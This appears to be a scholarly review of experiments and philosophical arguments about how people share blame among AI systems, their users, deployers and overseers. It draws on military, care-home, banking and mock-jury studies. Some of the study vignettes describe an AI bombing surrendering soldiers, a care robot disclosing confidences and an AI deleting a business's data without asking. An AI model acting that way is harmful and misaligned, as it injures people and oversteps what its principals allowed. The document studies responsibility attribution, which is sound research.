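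Altehenger and Menges also draw on the philosopher Tim Scanlon, who thinks that blaming someone means recognizing that they have damaged a relationship and changing one's attitude to them. For example, a passenger may stop trusting a ferry company after an accident. In the same way, they argue, someone whose AI system keeps neglecting the job it was supposed to put first can stop relying on it and look for another.

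They argue that it's unfair to blame a person who isn't blameworthy because blame hurts, and an innocent person shouldn't have to bear it. If blame doesn't hurt a machine, this objection to blaming it loses its force. They take more seriously the worry that blaming the machine lets the designer or the company off. They agree that this is sometimes a good enough reason to blame only the humans. But in other cases no human is at fault, or the culprit is out of reach and a victim needs someone to show solidarity right away.

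The comparison with the dead is less helpful than it seems. It shows that blame can be worthwhile when it doesn't reach its target, but slaveholders were blameworthy, which is surely part of why it makes sense to blame them. Protest and solidarity may not require blaming the machine either. A bystander can judge the car's act unacceptable and blame the manufacturer. Participants in both of Stuart and Kneer's experiments rated the act and the agent differently. People may stop relying on an unreliable AI system, but they also stop relying on a washing machine that ruins their clothes, and few would call that blame. Altehenger and Menges would answer that an AI system, unlike a washing machine, makes decisions and can meet or breach standards. Whether readers find their argument convincing probably depends on how important they think that difference is.

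Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, takes nearly the opposite position to theirs. On this view, a robot that reliably follows moral norms might count as morally responsible, but we might see no purpose in blaming or punishing it, even for a mass killing. We would instead blame or punish the humans behind it where we could.

Kropf, Spöck and Werner seek a middle position in *Blame the Robot* (2026), a paper on care robots and role responsibilities. According to the University of Graz's summary, they argue that such robots are suitable targets of "thin blame", and that this doesn't make them moral agents. In *Should Care Robots Answer?*, Kropf (2026) draws a related distinction between asking a robot to explain itself and holding it to account, which he calls thick blame. He imagines a robot leading a group discussion in a care home and revealing things a resident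 had told it in confidence. The resident can reasonably demand an explanation, since the robot's conduct affected him and it followed priorities that it may be able to report. But thick blame would be inappropriate, because the robot feels no remorse, can't meaningfully accept a sanction, and can't be sincere in the full sense.

Stuart and Kneer's participants could not mark such distinctions. They were asked how much blame Jarvis *deserves*, and Altehenger and Menges do not claim that today's machines deserve any. Giving the robot a 5 may well have been a mistake if the participant thought it had earned the blame, but may not have been if they were taking a stand for the people who got ill.

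## How blame is shared between a machine and the people behind it

Stuart and Kneer's participants rated only Jarvis, but Kneer and Christen asked about both the machine and the man who sent it. In their vignette, based on Sparrow's example of the autonomous aircraft, General Smith sends a combat aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. The pilot drops a bomb on a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, "an experienced human pilot", and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

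After exclusions, 307 people remained: 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. They rated from 1 to 7 how wrong it was to drop the bomb, then how responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths. For each agent, human or machine, they were asked about causal responsibility before moral responsibility, to discourage them from confusing the two.

The table shows the differences between the human-pilot and AI-pilot versions as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The overall figures come from a 2023 draft by Kneer and Christen.

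| Rating | Higher when the pilot was | All | US | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the bombing | no significant difference | .14 | .28 | .07 | .04 |
| Pilot's moral responsibility | human | .89 | .62 | .80 | 1.22 |
| General's moral responsibility | AI | .65 | .58 | .70 | .73 |
| Average of pilot and general | no significant difference | .16 | .04 | .22 | .33 |

Participants held EMEX2 much less responsible than Woods, but its average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale, both in the whole sample and in the United States and Germany separately. In Japan it did not differ significantly from the midpoint. Participants held the general more responsible when he had sent EMEX2 than when he had sent Woods. American and German participants clearly held him responsible when he had sent EMEX2, but not when he had sent Woods, while Japanese participants held him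 responsible in both cases.

In their discussion, Kneer and Christen write that people partly excuse humans higher up the chain of command who work with an autonomous system rather than with another human. Their own results show the opposite for General Smith, who was judged more harshly when he worked with the AI. They did find that people held the general who sent an AI less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself. But Smith ordered a raid on a factory, and it would be odd if people judged that as harshly as the pilot's bombing of men who had surrendered. Kneer and Christen also call their finding consistent with an experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, in which superiors escaped more punishment by delegating to machines than to people. The two findings seem to conflict, unless people are willing to hold a commander responsible but reluctant to punish him.

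The unchanged average for the pair is Kneer and Christen's main evidence for Danaher's retribution gap. They argue that if people shared the philosophers' view that nobody is responsible, the ratings for the general and his AI should have been at the bottom of the scale. That seems right, and it counts against the idea that ordinary people see a responsibility gap in this story. The average is weaker evidence that people have a fixed amount of responsibility to assign, because nobody rated the pair as a unit and the average combines two large shifts in opposite directions. A study of this size would also miss a true difference of .16 roughly seven times in ten, and the German figure of .33 is not trivial. Participants said nothing about punishment, so the desire for retribution remains an assumption. Kneer and Christen said in a footnote to their draft that the psychological evidence is mixed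 on whether people are natural retributivists.

This result comes from one war story, so it may depend on military rank. In *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction*, Kneer and Loi (2025) found results in the same direction in experiments with 1,276 participants across five areas where people use AI. Participants held human agents more responsible for harm than AI agents, and blamed the supervisors of AI more than the supervisors of humans.

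### Programmers and sellers

The two experiments with Jarvis and the one with General Smith included no question about the machine's designer. *Capable but Amoral* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study that Kneer also worked on, did include one. Its 428 participants played drone operators in a simulation. In one scenario, a drone could deliver gas masks to only one place after an explosion at a chemical factory. In the other, participants had to choose where to shoot down a terrorist's drone heading for a football stadium, knowing that the wreck might kill people on the ground. They had 30 seconds to choose between options such as an 83% chance of killing 34 people and a 51% chance of killing 87.

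Every player did one mission with a human expert and one with an AI. For some players the expert only gave advice, and for others the expert made the choice and the player could veto it. After each mission, players rated how morally responsible each party was for the collateral damage on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.39 for the human expert and 2.64 for the AI. The AI's programmer averaged 3.69 and its seller 3.81, which was not a significant difference.

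So people hold the makers more responsible than the machine. Tolmeijer and colleagues also describe part of the responsibility as shifting from the AI to its makers. To show a shift, they would have needed to ask a comparable question about the human expert, such as how responsible the officer who trained him or the agency that supplied him was. Without that question, we can't tell whether people hold an AI's makers more responsible than those who trained or supplied a human expert.

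The AI's score of 2.64 also looks low compared with EMEX2's, which was above the midpoint. This may be entirely because EMEX2 committed a war crime, whereas the drone AI gave reasonable advice in a hard situation. But people may also blame a machine more when the survey doesn't let them blame its programmer. A simple experiment could test this by giving half of the participants the option to blame the programmer.

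### Does a capable subordinate protect the boss?

The results for General Smith and for Shill & Co. in the fertilizer experiment can fit one pattern, though they may look like opposites. The more capable of bearing responsibility a subordinate seems, the less of it falls on the superior. General Smith was blamed more with the machine EMEX2 as a subordinate than with Woods, who seems more capable of bearing responsibility. Shill & Co. was blamed slightly less when it used the more sophisticated, social Jarvis, which also seems more capable of this than the basic version.

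Taken together, separate experiments suggest that replacing a person with a machine would expose the boss to more blame, and that making the machine seem more like a person would then reduce that added blame somewhat. This would reconcile two worries that otherwise conflict, but nobody has tested the inference directly.

The rival explanation of the company result could also apply to the general: people may be judging the superior's choice of subordinate, and an AI may seem a poor choice for a bombing raid. The wording of the war story encourages this, because Woods is described as "experienced", while EMEX2's description stresses its independence. Kneer and Loi's study is some evidence against this explanation, since it compared AI agents with human experts of equal capacity and the supervisors of AI still got more blame. But only about half of the participants trusted the two equally, and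 some of the others may have thought it careless to rely on the AI despite its stated abilities.

Two results don't fit the pattern. When Dawtry and Callan made a military robot more sophisticated, people blamed it more but didn't blame its commanding officer any less. In the drone simulation, players felt just as responsible when they worked with the AI as with the human expert (p = .940), although they considered the human far more responsible than the AI. The training may partly explain this second result, because it told players that they were ultimately responsible in every setting. People may also judge themselves differently from how they judge a general in a story. Still, the pattern is a hypothesis with two results in its favour and two against, and the company result was weak.

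### Ratings and shares

In all the studies so far in this section, people rated each party on a separate scale. The alternative is to have them divide a fixed total of blame among the parties, as juries in many American courts do when they split fault by percentage. A separate rating shows how harshly people judge a party, while a share shows how that party compares with the others.

Suppose people rate a commander 4 and his human pilot 6, which gives the commander 40% of the total. If an AI that people rate 4 replaces the pilot, the commander's share rises to 50%, even though his own rating hasn't changed. A researcher who looked only at shares would conclude that responsibility had moved to the commander. The result for General Smith is informative because his own rating went up, which the arithmetic of shares can't explain.

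Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, used shares. In four studies with 1,801 participants in total, a two-member team at a bank makes a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants. An audit faults the team without saying which member went wrong, and participants move a slider between the two. In the last study, an employee called Jo got 64 points out of 100 when her teammate was an AI and 55 when it was a colleague. Participants who imagined themselves in Jo's place took 56 and 45. (The name is meant to be neutral, so Jo could equally be a man.)

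Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that working with an AI shifts responsibility towards the human, even when people are judging themselves. But participants divided responsibility on a single slider, so this is the same as finding that people hold an AI less responsible than they would a colleague. It doesn't show that they think worse of Jo. In the first study, participants took 48 points of responsibility when their teammate was an AI, compared with 41 when it was a colleague, but they still assigned slightly more than half to the AI.

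The results suggest that rank isn't essential, because Jo and the AI are teammates and neither commands the other. They also bear on Kneer and Stuart's idea that people blame machines because they think machines can have guilty minds. In the second study, participants thought the AI was less autonomous than a human colleague, and this statistically accounted for a little under half of the extra responsibility they gave the human. In the last study, participants saw less of a mind in the AI than in a human colleague, but that difference did not account for the effect. Nyilasy and colleagues take this to mean that people care more about whether an AI is free to choose within its role than about whether it can think or feel.

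The comparison is somewhat biased against the mind ratings, though. Participants used the same kind of slider to divide autonomy and responsibility between the two teammates, but rated the teammate's mind on an ordinary seven-point scale. Answers in the same format tend to correlate for that reason alone. The question about minds also combined remembering things and making plans with telling right from wrong, so it was an imprecise measure of anything like *mens rea*.

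### Where the machine's share goes

American courts can't assign an AI system a share of the blame, because it is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked what happens to the blame people would have given it. They had 199 Americans act as jurors, each judging two of four cases. In the four cases, scammers clone a voice from TikTok videos to fake a kidnapping; a man with kidney problems follows a weight-loss plan that a friend got from an AI; an editor gives an AI an author's manuscript, which then leaks; and an AI deletes a business's data.

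The mock jurors first learned that a party is legally at fault if it acted without reasonable care, the harm probably would not have happened otherwise, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. After learning that the AI could not bear fault, they divided the 100% again among the other three.

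Of the 190 participants who passed the checks for both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. They did so in nearly 40% of answers about the leaked manuscript and under 10% of those about the weight-loss plan. Some blamed the AI itself because it had deleted important data without asking anyone. Another participant said the AI was partly at fault but could only delete what the deployer's settings allowed.

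The fault people assigned to the AI was only weakly correlated with how much mind they saw in such systems. The correlation was .12 with their belief that AI can plan and control itself and .11 with their belief that it can feel pain and pleasure, and both confidence intervals included zero. This is limited evidence against Kneer and Stuart, because Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems people use every day rather than the ones in the stories. Two-thirds of participants also rated AI's capacity for both pain and pleasure at zero, so there was little variation in those ratings to correlate with fault.

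Three participants happened to divide the fault for the leaked manuscript identically at first, and then went separate ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second answer, participant A | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Participant A gave the AI's 15 points to the deployer. Participant B kept the other three parties' shares in the same proportions, which means multiplying each by 100 / (100 − *a*), where *a* is the AI's share. Here that is 100/85, which turns 10, 40 and 35 into about 12, 47 and 41. Participant C raised the victim's share by 15 points and the user's by 10, so the deployer's share fell even though the three parties now had 15 more points between them.

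Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's share of the blame ends up with the victim or the user. They found leakage in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%) when measuring against A's answer, and in 26 of 95 (27%) when measuring against B's. The second count excludes two answers that had given the AI all the blame and so had no proportions to preserve.

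Which figure matters depends on whether the deployer should take on the machine's fault. An employer normally takes on an employee's, and someone who thinks of the AI that way will find the 73% troubling. But a person who rescales like B has simply not treated the AI's exclusion as a reason to change their view of the others. The 27% is therefore the better evidence that people came to think worse of the victim or the user. Even that may be slightly too high, because no group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, and some people may simply have changed their minds.

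The consequences for a victim can be large. A victim might lose $100,000 in a state that subtracts the victim's own share of the fault and makes each defendant pay only its own part. If the user has no money, the victim gets $55,000 from the deployer under A's answer and only $30,000 under C's. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, which would let the victim collect from either one everything the two owe together. Under C's answer, the victim could then recover $75,000 from the deployer. This would make up for the blame shifted to the user but not for the 15 points shifted to the victim, who would have been owed $90,000 under A's answer.

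The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a related problem, in which the nearest human operator takes too much of the responsibility for an automated system's failure. Jo at the bank and the user in C's answer are both in that position. People don't always assign responsibility this way, however. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gabriel Lima and others in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, and expected the developers to pay more. Nguyen and colleagues' own experiment can't separate developers from deployers, because it treats the company behind the AI as a single party.

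Under joint and several liability, jurors might assign a little fault to a blameless company so that the victim gets paid. In the last part of the experiment, participants divided the fault again, this time with a calculator showing what each party would owe under a particular liability rule. Telling them about joint and several liability raised the proportion who gave the deployer any fault by an estimated 0.6 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 7.5, so a modest increase remains possible.
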